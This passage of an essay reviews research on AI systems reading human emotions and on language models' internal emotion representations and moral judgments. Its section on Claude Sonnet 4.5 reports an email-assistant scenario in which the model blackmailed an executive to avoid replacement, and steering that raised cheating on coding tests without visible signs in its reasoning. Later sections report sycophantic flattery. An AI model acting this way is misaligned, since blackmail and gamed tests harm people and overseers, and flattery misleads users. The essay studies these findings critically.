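Reading a person's emotional display avoids this problem, because it can show that they dislike something the machine would not mind. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program could use people's facial expressions to learn what they want when they are not trying to teach it.

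The researchers recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but they knew only that their reactions were being recorded. Six of the researchers then watched the faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did clearly better. Together they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

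A neural network trained on the recordings also beat chance. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used each viewer's face to update its guesses about the objects as it drove. It scored better than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended with a ranking that would lead to the best driving. The network also had some success at ranking a robot arm's attempts to sort cans for recycling, although it was trained only on reactions to the taxi.

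Random guessing is a low standard to beat, and Cui and colleagues list several reasons why the task is hard. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A reaction may come late, or early if the viewer sees a crash coming, so the program has to work out which event it belongs to. The viewers also had nothing to look at but the game, whereas someone at home may scowl at a phone message while the robot is sorting the rubbish. If the robot treats the scowl as a reaction to its work, it makes the same mistake as a person who blames a colleague for a bad mood caused by the weather.

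People can also mislead such a system on purpose. Cui and colleagues warn that anyone who knows a robot adapts to their reactions can fake those reactions to steer it, which could harm others in places such as hospitals. Hiding distress can make a harmful action look harmless, and faking distress does the opposite.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated agents that each try to keep their own energy level steady. A fixed function turns an agent's energy level into a pattern of five numbers, its "expression". Each agent learns to infer energy from expression by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then uses what it has learned to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

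This works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same function. A robot with a low battery does not frown, so it can't learn what a person's frown means by studying itself. In one of the two environments, agents helped their partners somewhat even with an untrained decoder, which turned expressions into more or less arbitrary estimates. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and say it needs further experiments.

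Reading and imagining fail in different cases, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. When the warehouse robot switches off the light, the display shows 0, but a robot that estimated the worker's position from its own collisions could still get −8. If she is allergic to its cleaning fluid, the robot may imagine no harm, but her coughing will reveal it. A robot that used both could treat a large gap between the two estimates as a reason to stop and ask her. Bussmann and colleagues similarly suggest letting the other signal when the robot's guess is badly wrong. But if the robot's reward also depends on that signal, the robot may learn to suppress it. Designers would also need evidence the robot can't influence, such as injury records or interviews that someone else conducts later.

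### Knowing about distress without acting on it

An agent can estimate another's state perfectly and still do nothing about it. Yoshida and Man showed this in a simulation based on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a Partner, which cannot act. Each agent has high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at every step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

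A Possessor whose reward depended only on its own energy rarely passed any food, and letting it see the Partner's energy level made almost no difference. It began to share only when the Partner's need counted as part of its own, at half the weight (β = 1/3). With this link but no view of the Partner's energy level, it passed food often, but more or less regardless of whether the Partner needed it. When it could also see the Partner's energy level, it passed food more often when that level was low.

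The result follows partly from how the program is set up, since a program that maximises its own energy gains nothing from information about someone else's unless helping them raises its own. But the result still counts against the hope that machines will treat people well once they understand them. Better emotion recognition would, for example, help a salesperson's program find the moment when a customer is too tired to refuse.

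Representing another's distress in the same way as one's own may not be enough either. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for artificial versions of mirror neurons, which are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Wyrick trained small networks on a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, hop across rough ground and lose energy. A character with no energy can't move, which keeps the other from getting far. Giving up one unit of energy restores two to the partner. The networks learned without reward, by copying the best action for Frog, which a formula had calculated for about six million game positions.

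In one network that Wyrick examined, four of the 17 units in the first layer became more active when either character was in trouble. One of them averaged 0.003 when both were fine, between 0.04 and 0.06 when one was in distress, and 0.13 when both were. Wyrick traced the strongest connections from these units towards the network's choice of action. One path, which carried almost only shared distress, led to "leap", which gets Frog himself off the rough ground. A second path, from units that responded mainly to Toad's distress, led to "help". A third combined both kinds of unit and also led to "help".

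This resembles the difference between personal distress and empathic concern. A signal that did not distinguish Toad's trouble from Frog's led to escape, and the network chose "help" only when it had information about whose trouble it was. The parallel is suggestive, but it comes from a single small network. Wyrick inferred the units' roles from the strength of their connections, and switching the units off would test those roles more directly. The training examples also included helping whenever that was Frog's best move, so the network did not learn to help through anything like sympathy. The mirror pattern peaked early in training and then faded while the network continued to improve, which suggests that playing well did not require much of it.

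### Partners who take advantage

An agent that does give weight to others faces a different difficulty. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) used the same weighted average in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

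When both agents had the same β, they cooperated with each other in half of the rounds if β was about 0.40 and in more than 80% if it was 0.50. Agents with a β of 0 mostly defected, even when they could learn to predict their partner's moves. This supports what Yoshida and Man found in a very different task.

But when an agent with a β of 0.6 met one with a β of 0, the first cooperated and the second defected round after round, so the first scored 0 points each time and the second scored 5. This follows from the payoffs. If the partner cooperates, an agent that also cooperates loses 2 points, because it gets 3 instead of 5, and its partner gains 3. Cooperating is then worthwhile if 3β is more than 2(1 − β), or when β is above 0.4. If the partner defects, an agent that cooperates loses only 1 point and its partner gains 4, so cooperating is worthwhile at any β above 0.2. Under this formula,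 an agent needs less concern for others to cooperate with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates.

Learning more about the partner does not solve this. Albarracin and colleagues point out that even an agent that correctly predicts another defection cannot withdraw its concern while β is fixed. The formula has no equivalent of the resentment that Smith's impartial spectator can share with a victim. Designers could lower β for partners who exploit the agent, but the agent would then have to distinguish a cheat from someone with a good reason to refuse, as Ben failed to do when he marked Ann down for refusing to help Carl.

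### Emotion recognition at work and at school

All the agents in these simulations act on small grids or in simple games, where a display is a colour or a few numbers. A machine that worked among people would have to read real faces and voices. Programs label emotions almost perfectly in photographs of actors posing standard expressions, but they do much worse on AffectNet, a large collection of photographs from the internet. By 2024, the best published programs, choosing among seven or eight emotions, matched the human annotator's label for roughly two thirds of its pictures.

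Even that figure measures only how often a program agrees with a person who looked at the photograph, not how often it is right about what the person pictured feels. Two people who labelled the same AffectNet pictures agreed on only about 61% of them. A program could match every label and still repeat the labellers' mistakes. Psychologists also dispute how much a face reveals about someone's feelings.

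Errors in detecting distress matter more if they are more common with some people than with others. Suppose the warehouse robot, with β at 0.5, takes the shortcut near many workers, and its camera sometimes misses their distress and records 0. If it detects the distress 70% of the time, the shortcut scores an average of 5 − 4 × 0.7 = 2.2, still below the 3.5 for the long way round. But near workers whose distress it detects only 30% of the time, the shortcut averages 3.8. A robot that can tell the workers apart will learn to go round most of them and cut in front of those whose faces it reads badly. Cui and colleagues raise a related concern, that a program may work less well for groups who are rare in its training data.

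McStay and Bakir argue that nobody should judge people at work, at school or in policing by emotions a machine has inferred, because outward behaviour is not a reliable guide to a person's inner state. Their guest post discusses a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and Hume, a firm that sells emotion-reading software and is named after the philosopher. They grant that Hume's methods are more precise than older ones, which assumed a handful of basic emotions, but note that they still infer feelings from outward signs. They call sensing and responding to emotions "weak empathy", and reserve "strong empathy" for sharing feelings and taking responsibility for others, which they think machines cannot do.

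Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science, including how much emotional expressions vary between cultures and situations. It also mentions the imbalance of power in these settings, since an employee or a pupil can't easily refuse.

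The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of typing, so a program that judges someone's mood from the words of an email alone falls outside it. According to the European Commission's guidelines, so does a system that detects tiredness in a pilot, because tiredness is a physical state rather than an emotion. Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition under stricter rules, and they generally have to tell people about it.

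In the EU, a camera that flagged the colleague's distress at the weekly meeting would probably be illegal, even if her employer had installed it to protect her. Under the guidelines, the exception for medical and safety reasons does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. Some employees will lose help they would have welcomed. But a worker who knows that her employer is using a camera to detect emotions in her face has a new reason to hide them.

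## How language models respond to emotional signals

Suppose the colleague goes back to her desk after the meeting and tells a chatbot that her manager took credit for her work and that she wants to scream. The European ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover typed messages like hers. The language model behind the chatbot has only her account of what happened, and her anger is part of that account.

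In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested a message much like hers. They wanted to know what happens inside one of the company's language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when it processes emotional text.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a token is a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to the concept of one emotion. The further the activity points in the "angry" direction, the more the model's processing involves the concept of anger.

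Sofroniew and colleagues found these directions in four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, showing the emotion through what characters did and said but never naming it.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one. They started at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
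3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
4. They removed patterns of activity that were also prominent in unemotional conversations.

The researchers then wrote 12 messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, which suggested anger, a coworker had taken credit for the user's work for months and had just won a promotion with it. Each message generally produced strong activity along the vector for the emotion it suggested. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, activity along the vectors changed with how dangerous the dose was, so the vectors do not respond only to emotional words.

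The vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar directions. The vectors differ most along a dimension that correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and another dimension correlates with ratings of arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a basic check, since a much simpler program might find the same structure in the emotion words themselves.

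Steering tests whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activity while it runs. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity, raised this to 72%. Adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the results.

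Steering with the "desperate" vector also changed how often the model cheated on programming tests that had no honest solution, from about 5% of runs with strong steering away from it to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one run where steering towards it led to cheating, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Someone who reads only what a model writes can therefore miss an emotion concept that is influencing what it does.

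Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour when researchers manipulate it, but not how much the vector contributes in ordinary use. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, but there were only six versions.

Zou and colleagues had already found similar directions in other models and used them to change how often a model refused requests. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text and tests whether steering carries over from one kind of input or one model to another.

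Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions", and they stress that it does not imply the model has any subjective experience. They also found that the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a program to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

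### The user's emotion and the reply

If the model caught the user's emotion, as people do in emotional contagion, the emotion in its reply would match the emotion in the message. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages whose emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. In one, the user says that AI makes them nervous. Activity along the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with activity just before the reply began. The activity just before the reply also correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87) than the activity at the end of the message did (0.59).

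The researchers chose messages that would separate the two emotions, so the low correlation shows that the model can keep them apart, but not that it usually does. When a user shares good news, the user's joy and a joyful reply would presumably occur together.

The "loving" vector rose before the reply to each of the eight messages, including one about 3,000-year-old honey from Egyptian tombs and one about a boring sales report. The increase even for messages like these looks more like general friendliness than sympathy with someone's distress.

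Better evidence that the model distinguishes between people comes from a separate set of dialogues, in which the researchers randomly assigned each speaker an emotion. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The two sets are nearly orthogonal, so activity along one can change without changing activity along the other. The model can therefore represent an angry user and a calm reply at the same time. Similarly, Wyrick's small network helped only when it had information about whose trouble it was.

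The same "present speaker" vectors apply to the user during the user's turn and to the assistant during the assistant's turn, and they work just as well for two invented characters. The model therefore does not seem to reserve a special set of vectors for its own character. This is closer to how a novelist keeps track of a cast than to how a person distinguishes their own anger from a friend's. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react to it, which would be equally useful for writing a caring reply or a manipulative one.

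The most interesting result for theories of sympathy comes from a message in which a user says Tylenol has relieved their pain and asks for help getting more. In one version they have taken 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, and in the other 8,000, which could kill them. The "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, and the gap was largest just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector's activity reflected the danger rather than the user's mood. Smith similarly described onlookers who feel anguish for a person unaware of their own condition.

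The model could produce this result without feeling anything. It learned from human writing, in which a dangerous overdose usually leads to alarm, and representing that alarm helps it predict the text that follows. But the result shows that a system can respond to a person's situation, not just to the feeling they report. An observer needs to do the same for someone who has learned to hide distress or to expect too little. An injustice that the victim doesn't mind would be harder to notice, though, because an overdose is a physical danger with a well-known threshold.

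One transcript comes closer to moral perception. A user asked how to get more engagement from young, low-income players who were already spending heavily on games of chance. The model refused, and the "angry" vector was active while it listed the harms this could do. Nobody in the conversation was angry, and the people at risk were not there to complain. However, the researchers found this case by looking through the transcripts with the most activity along particular vectors. They didn't test whether removing the "angry" activity would have changed the answer, so that activity may have contributed to the refusal or only accompanied it.

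### When warmth becomes flattery

A system that responds to people's feelings can respond too much. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Researchers trace it partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. A sycophantic model resembles the warehouse robot that switched off the light, because its training rewards a sign that the user is pleased, whether or not the reply helped. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it flattered people excessively.

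Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect sycophancy. In one example, a user says their paintings predict the future and they are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model disagreed politely, asked how many paintings had not come true, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. It also said the fear was real and worth talking to someone about. When the researchers added the "loving" vector at 10% of the typical size of the model's activity, the model called the paintings a "profound gift" and suggested the user had extraordinary intuition. When they subtracted the same amount, it rejected the belief more bluntly.

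The same trade-off appeared in their sycophancy test. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher, so making a model colder is a poor way to reduce sycophancy. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

The model did better in its unsteered reply to the painter, where it treated the user's fear as a sign that the user needed help but not as evidence that the paintings came true. In the sycophantic reply, it treated the user's feelings as a reason to accept the belief. A friend can make the same mistake by taking the colleague's distress as a reason to agree that the manager is a thief. Agreeing may comfort her, but it won't help her find out whether the manager credited her on an earlier slide.

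The way people ask for advice may also affect how often a model criticises them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 stories from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the instructions required a verdict, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When the models got the same stories without instructions, this fell to 9.2%, and they mostly offered support and practical advice.

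Part of the fall is harmless, because in 21% of the free-form replies to unaltered stories the models blamed nobody and gave no verdict. Another language model also sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and even people often disagreed about how to sort them. But a person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot rarely asks for a formal ruling, so they will probably get the more supportive reply.

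### Using a feeling as evidence

A judge uses an emotion as evidence if the emotion changes the judgment only as much as it bears on the question. If the emotion changes the judgment even when it is irrelevant, it has swayed the judge. We often can't tell which happened from a single case, because the judge may reach the same conclusion either way.

Suppose the colleague's account alone gives a 50% chance that the manager wronged her, and her anger is as good a sign of a wrong as her flush was in the meeting. Her anger should then raise the estimate to 80%. Now suppose she mentions that she quit smoking on Monday and has been furious with everyone since. She would be about as angry whether or not the manager had wronged her, so the estimate should stay near 50%. A model that estimates 80% in both cases is being swayed by her anger. Schwarz and Clore used the same logic when they gave sad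 students a reason to blame the room for their mood.

An ideal judge would therefore respond to some emotions in some cases. A model whose judgments never change with anyone's feelings may be ignoring useful evidence.

### Emotions of the person who acted

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, measured how much an added emotion changes a model's moral ratings. They took 4,678 situations from a collection based on the same Reddit forum, choosing those where people disagree about the norm involved. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked a positive and a negative emotion and added each in a short phrase. For example, the narrator was "feeling joy" in one version of "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from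 1 to 7.

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what a person deserves, in groups of four. In one group, the narrator expects their boyfriend to take them to dinner. This is reasonable if the reason is the couple's anniversary or the narrator's birthday, but not if it is that his brother died or that the narrator cheated on him. The researchers counted how often an added emotion changed which pair of claims a model rated higher.

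The table shows the average change in ratings for the contested situations and how often the order changed within the groups of claims. The number before "B" in a model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Who rated | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Order changed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
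| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models judge acts more acceptable, that negative emotions make them judge acts less acceptable, and that smaller models shift more. The two smallest models fit this description well, but only four of the seven shifted in the expected direction for both kinds of emotion, and the strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, hardly shifted. The shifts were about as large in situations where most people agree about the norm, so models' uncertainty in difficult cases can't be the only cause.

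Remorse and relief were exceptions. Remorse is unpleasant but generally made acts more acceptable to the models, while relief is pleasant but often made them less acceptable. The models may be responding to what an emotion implies and not only to whether it is pleasant. A narrator who feels remorse seems to recognise a wrong, while one who feels relief may have expected trouble. All four people who rated a sample of the situations also gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse. When Saim and Jiang left out remorse and relief, the average shifts moved closer to the pattern they expected.

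Some of these changes are reasonable. One phrase the researchers used was "out of", as in "out of anger", which gives the person's motive. Hume and Smith both thought that motives matter to moral judgment, so a reader should rate an act done out of compassion differently from the same act done out of anger. Changes in these cases therefore can't show that the emotion swayed the model.

The claims about desert are better evidence of sway, because whether someone deserves something usually doesn't depend on how they feel when they say so. Anger lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by 1.50 points in Qwen-3-8B and by 2.02 in Qwen-3-30B. Negative emotions generally lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. This is worrying because people with a just complaint are often angry about it. If the colleague wrote "Feeling anger, I deserve credit for the analysis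 because I did it", such a model might rate her claim as less acceptable than if she had left out the first two words.

Several features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain:

- The models saw all three versions of a situation together, and the instructions told them to consider how much the emotions changed its acceptability. This may have encouraged them to find a difference. A person who asks a chatbot for advice sends only one version.
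- GPT-5.1 chose emotions that would create a strong moral contrast, so the results don't show what an emotion picked at random would do. It was also one of the models that rated the results.
- By the formula Saim and Jiang give, the order counts as changed even if the model was wrong at first and the emotion corrected it.
- Models do not always give the same answer twice. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when nothing had changed. Those verdicts are not the same as ratings, but changes of order in 3% or 4% of groups could be mostly noise.

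The comparison with people is even weaker. Four people rated 100 situations, and Saim and Jiang conclude that humans do not show the systematic shifts they found in models. But the four people varied widely, with negative emotions changing their average ratings by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. If we treat them as a sample of people in general, the 95% confidence interval for the average shift runs from about −0.5 to +1.0, a range that includes the shifts of most of the models. The data suggest that Qwen-3-8B reacts to negative emotions differently from people, but they don't establish a difference between people and the stronger models.

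The experiment also provides little evidence about sympathy with victims, because in the contested situations the emotion belongs to the person whose act the model is judging. A fairer test would add the emotion of the person affected by the act and sometimes give it an unrelated cause. Saim and Jiang told GPT-5.1 not to explain any emotion, so their results can't show whether models discount feelings with unrelated causes.

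### Do models miss emotional cues?

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven models judge 10,826 posts from the same Reddit forum and explain their verdicts, then used a program to sort the explanations by theme, such as fairness, harm or feelings. The models mentioned feelings less than any other theme, and less often than people on Reddit did. Saim and Jiang cite the study as showing that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on.

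In one post, a woman refused to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, whose social anxiety made it hard to ask shop staff for it. Most of the models weighed the sister's need for support against the value of facing her fears. The top comment on Reddit condemned the woman for refusing, given what her sister needed to buy, and argued that the sister could have practised facing her fears by ordering a coffee. The models were given the same information but did not spell out what needing emergency contraception meant for a frightened teenager.

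When the models did mention feelings, they often judged the narrator more harshly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku were much less likely to clear the narrator in those cases, by nearly 30% for Claude Haiku. Reddit comments showed a similar pattern. This may simply be because explanations mention feelings when the narrator has hurt someone's feelings.

The two studies are compatible, since a model could easily miss an implied feeling and still give too much weight to a stated one. Saim and Jiang stated the emotion in a few words, while the Reddit posts often left it for the reader to infer. Explanations are also an unreliable record of what influenced a verdict, because an emotion vector can change what a model does without showing in its text. The models in the Reddit study are also old now. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked up emotions that messages implied but didn't name, although this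 doesn't show that it would use them well in a moral judgment.

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added short remarks by the narrator to 2,939 newer posts, self-critical ones, such as "I feel like I messed up here", shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator. The finding that remorse makes an act more acceptable comes from a study that asked a different question, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Remorse may improve our view of the person, while a narrator's doubts about their own actions may suggest that the story leaves out something bad.

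Narrators often hurt their case by defending themselves. One narrator had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. At first, three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-justifying remarks raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply side with whoever is talking, at least when they are instructed to give a verdict.

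It is less clear whether the models were right to change their verdicts. Confidence can be a sign that someone hasn't considered the other person's side, or that they are right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that the added remarks change both the evidence and how it is presented, so either could explain a changed verdict. They also found that retelling a story from a different point of view, often in the third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts even though it added no evidence, while adding remarks about blame changed 10.8%.

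### Paying to punish unfairness

In another kind of experiment, the judge reports their own emotion. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had people and language models watch one player divide 30 points with another. The split was either equal or favoured the first player, by up to 20 points to 10. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the first player's earnings to nothing by giving up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round. Before and after deciding, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was, from −100 to +100.

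The researchers compared 1,017 people with 1,017 simulated participants for each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each simulated participant received the age, gender and personality scores of one of the people. The simulated participants punished more often than people did. For three of the four models, their reported emotions were also more closely related to their decisions. The correlation between how pleasant the reported emotion was and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but simulated participants' punishment rose sharply once the split reached 16 to 14 and then stayed high.

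The correlations alone don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models gave emotion more weight than cost. A model that applies the rule "punish any unequal split" would also rate every unequal split negatively, since people usually describe unfairness in negative terms. The ratings and punishments would then correlate even if neither caused the other. The points also had no value to the models, so it's unsurprising that cost restrained them less. People could exchange their points for money, although even the highest cost was worth only about one US cent.

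In a second experiment, the researchers removed the request to rate emotions, and both people and models punished less. The request had a larger effect on three of the models than on people. Asking for emotion ratings changed the decision even though the split and the cost stayed the same.

This could mean that the request brought out an emotion-like state that was already there, or that a model that has just written "−80" tends to continue with a decision that fits it, as a writer would after describing a character as furious. Liu and colleagues gave some human participants a maths problem instead, which ruled out the possibility that answering any question on the same grid increases punishment in people. They report no such comparison for models.

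The result complicates one proposal for making models safer. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could train or instruct models to report emotional considerations as part of their reasoning, so users can see what may be influencing an answer. If asking for such a report makes a model more punitive, the request changes the judgment that the report was supposed to explain. A company that used a model to help settle the colleague's complaint would need to compare the model's verdicts with and without the request before relying on either.

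## Whether a system without feelings could use emotions as moral input

If the company used a model to help settle the colleague's complaint, the model would have to detect, perhaps from her message or the slides, that the manager may have harmed her. It would have to weigh that harm, for example against the damage an accusation would do to him. Something would also have to make it act on the result, such as by passing on her complaint without being told to.

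Noticing someone's distress, wanting to help and judging how serious the harm is are different tasks, and people can do one well and another badly. A con artist may detect a widow's loneliness at once and have no wish to help her. A small child may rush over to a crying friend with no idea how serious the injury is. A machine might also do one of these tasks well and another badly. Philosophers and researchers who disagree about how a machine could take account of emotions are partly discussing different tasks. Some think it would need sympathy, while others think it could simply read people's emotions. Others propose internal states that work like feelings, or think the machine would need something of its own to lose.

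### Sympathy as a requirement

Barbosa and Costa (2024), in *The heart of an AI*, argue that machines need sympathy. They begin with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a policeman from a sinking car and leaves a 12-year-old girl in another, because it calculated that he had the better chance of surviving. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging what is right in a particular situation takes a moral sense, not just general rules.
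2. People develop a moral sense by feeling sympathy and refining it in their dealings with one another.
3. Machines do not feel sympathy, at least for now.

Some writers conclude that a machine can apply a general standard, such as a rule for deciding which patients to treat first in a pandemic, but will miss what is special about one person's case.

They compare such a machine to a researcher who studies pigeons, which navigate partly by the Earth's magnetic field. After years of watching, the researcher might predict where the pigeons will fly, but still couldn't find a route by the magnetic field, because people lack that sense. In the same way, a machine might learn to recognise joy or pain in a face without gaining a moral sense.

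But people do navigate by the magnetic field, using a compass, so the researcher can get the information without having the pigeons' sense. It is harder to say what would serve as a compass for right and wrong. A compass responds to the field itself, whereas a machine that learns from people's reactions is more like someone who follows the pigeons, and it will go wrong when the people do. Barbosa and Costa's own example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from social media users to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down within a day. Barbosa and Costa say Tay could not grasp what was wrong with its posts. That is true, but ordinary feelings, which the people who taught it presumably had, didn't stop them from teaching it.

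Later models respond to the details of a case. For example, the activation of Claude's "terrified" vector tracked the size of an overdose even though the user was cheerful. If such models feel nothing, this counts against the claim that a machine without sympathy can apply only general standards, but it doesn't show that anything motivates the machine to help.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He imagines a man named Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam enters the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Most people would find this shallow, though nobody would mind if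 he used an app to calculate his mortgage payments.

Sparrow argues that a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later thinks the app was wrong, any remorse he feels will be about his own choice. The weight of moral advice also depends on the life of the person who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced a similar choice and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show real remorse, so Sparrow thinks it can offer only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics".

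The example is convincing about Adam, who lets the app decide for him, but less so about an app that tells him something he has missed. If the app pointed out that his father had twice refused similar treatment, that fact would matter regardless of who or what had noticed it. Sparrow can accept this, because he agrees that facts can help and compares a machine's advice to a book's. His argument gives people a reason to do the final weighing themselves, but a machine could still detect harms and report them.

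### Reading distress as a doctor reads pain

A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can still treat one. She asks the patient to rate his pain from 0 to 10, watches his face as she presses his back, and gives him a painkiller. Emotions carry information about what harms people, and on this view a machine could use that information without having emotions, just as the doctor can respond to the patient's pain without feeling it.

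The doctor uses two kinds of evidence. She treats the patient's wince like an instrument reading, which may be more or less reliable. His statement "It's an eight" is testimony, so she can ask what he means by it, and he can correct her if she misunderstands. A machine that only reads faces has no testimony, so it may record the colleague as angry when she would have said she was tired.

The closest human test involves people born unable to feel pain. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 of them with other people. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words and judged pain from facial expressions in much the same way. But when they watched videos of painful accidents in which the victim showed no sign of pain, those who had never felt pain gave lower and more varied ratings. This suggests that an observer can learn a lot about pain without having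 felt it, but is likely to underestimate it when the victim doesn't show it. The comparison with machines is imperfect because these people did have other unpleasant feelings, such as fear and grief.

*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) includes a dialogue in which a sceptic objects that we know it is bad to punch people because we have felt pain, not because many people on the internet say so. An enthusiastic robot-builder replies that pain is a state to avoid, such as damage to the body, so a robot with damage sensors could learn which events cause damage and work out that punching is bad. But this robot would learn which events damage robots, so if it had a steel face, it might conclude that punches are harmless.

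The sceptic's objection is also weaker than it seems, since a man can know that childbirth hurts without experiencing it. A better version is that a reading of eight doesn't include the information that eight is worse than two, or that either is bad. If people supplied that information, a machine could compare harms much as a hospital does when it treats the most serious cases first. Reading emotions may therefore be enough to detect many harms, and to weigh them if people provide the standard. But it would not move the machine to act, as shown by the simulated agents that could see a partner's need and ignored it.

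### Functional emotions and character

Perhaps a machine doesn't need to feel anything as long as it has states with the same effects as emotions. Guilt draws a person's attention to the victim, and anger makes people object. If a machine's internal states had these effects, it might not matter for the victim whether the machine felt them. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are good evidence that such states can exist, since researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing them.

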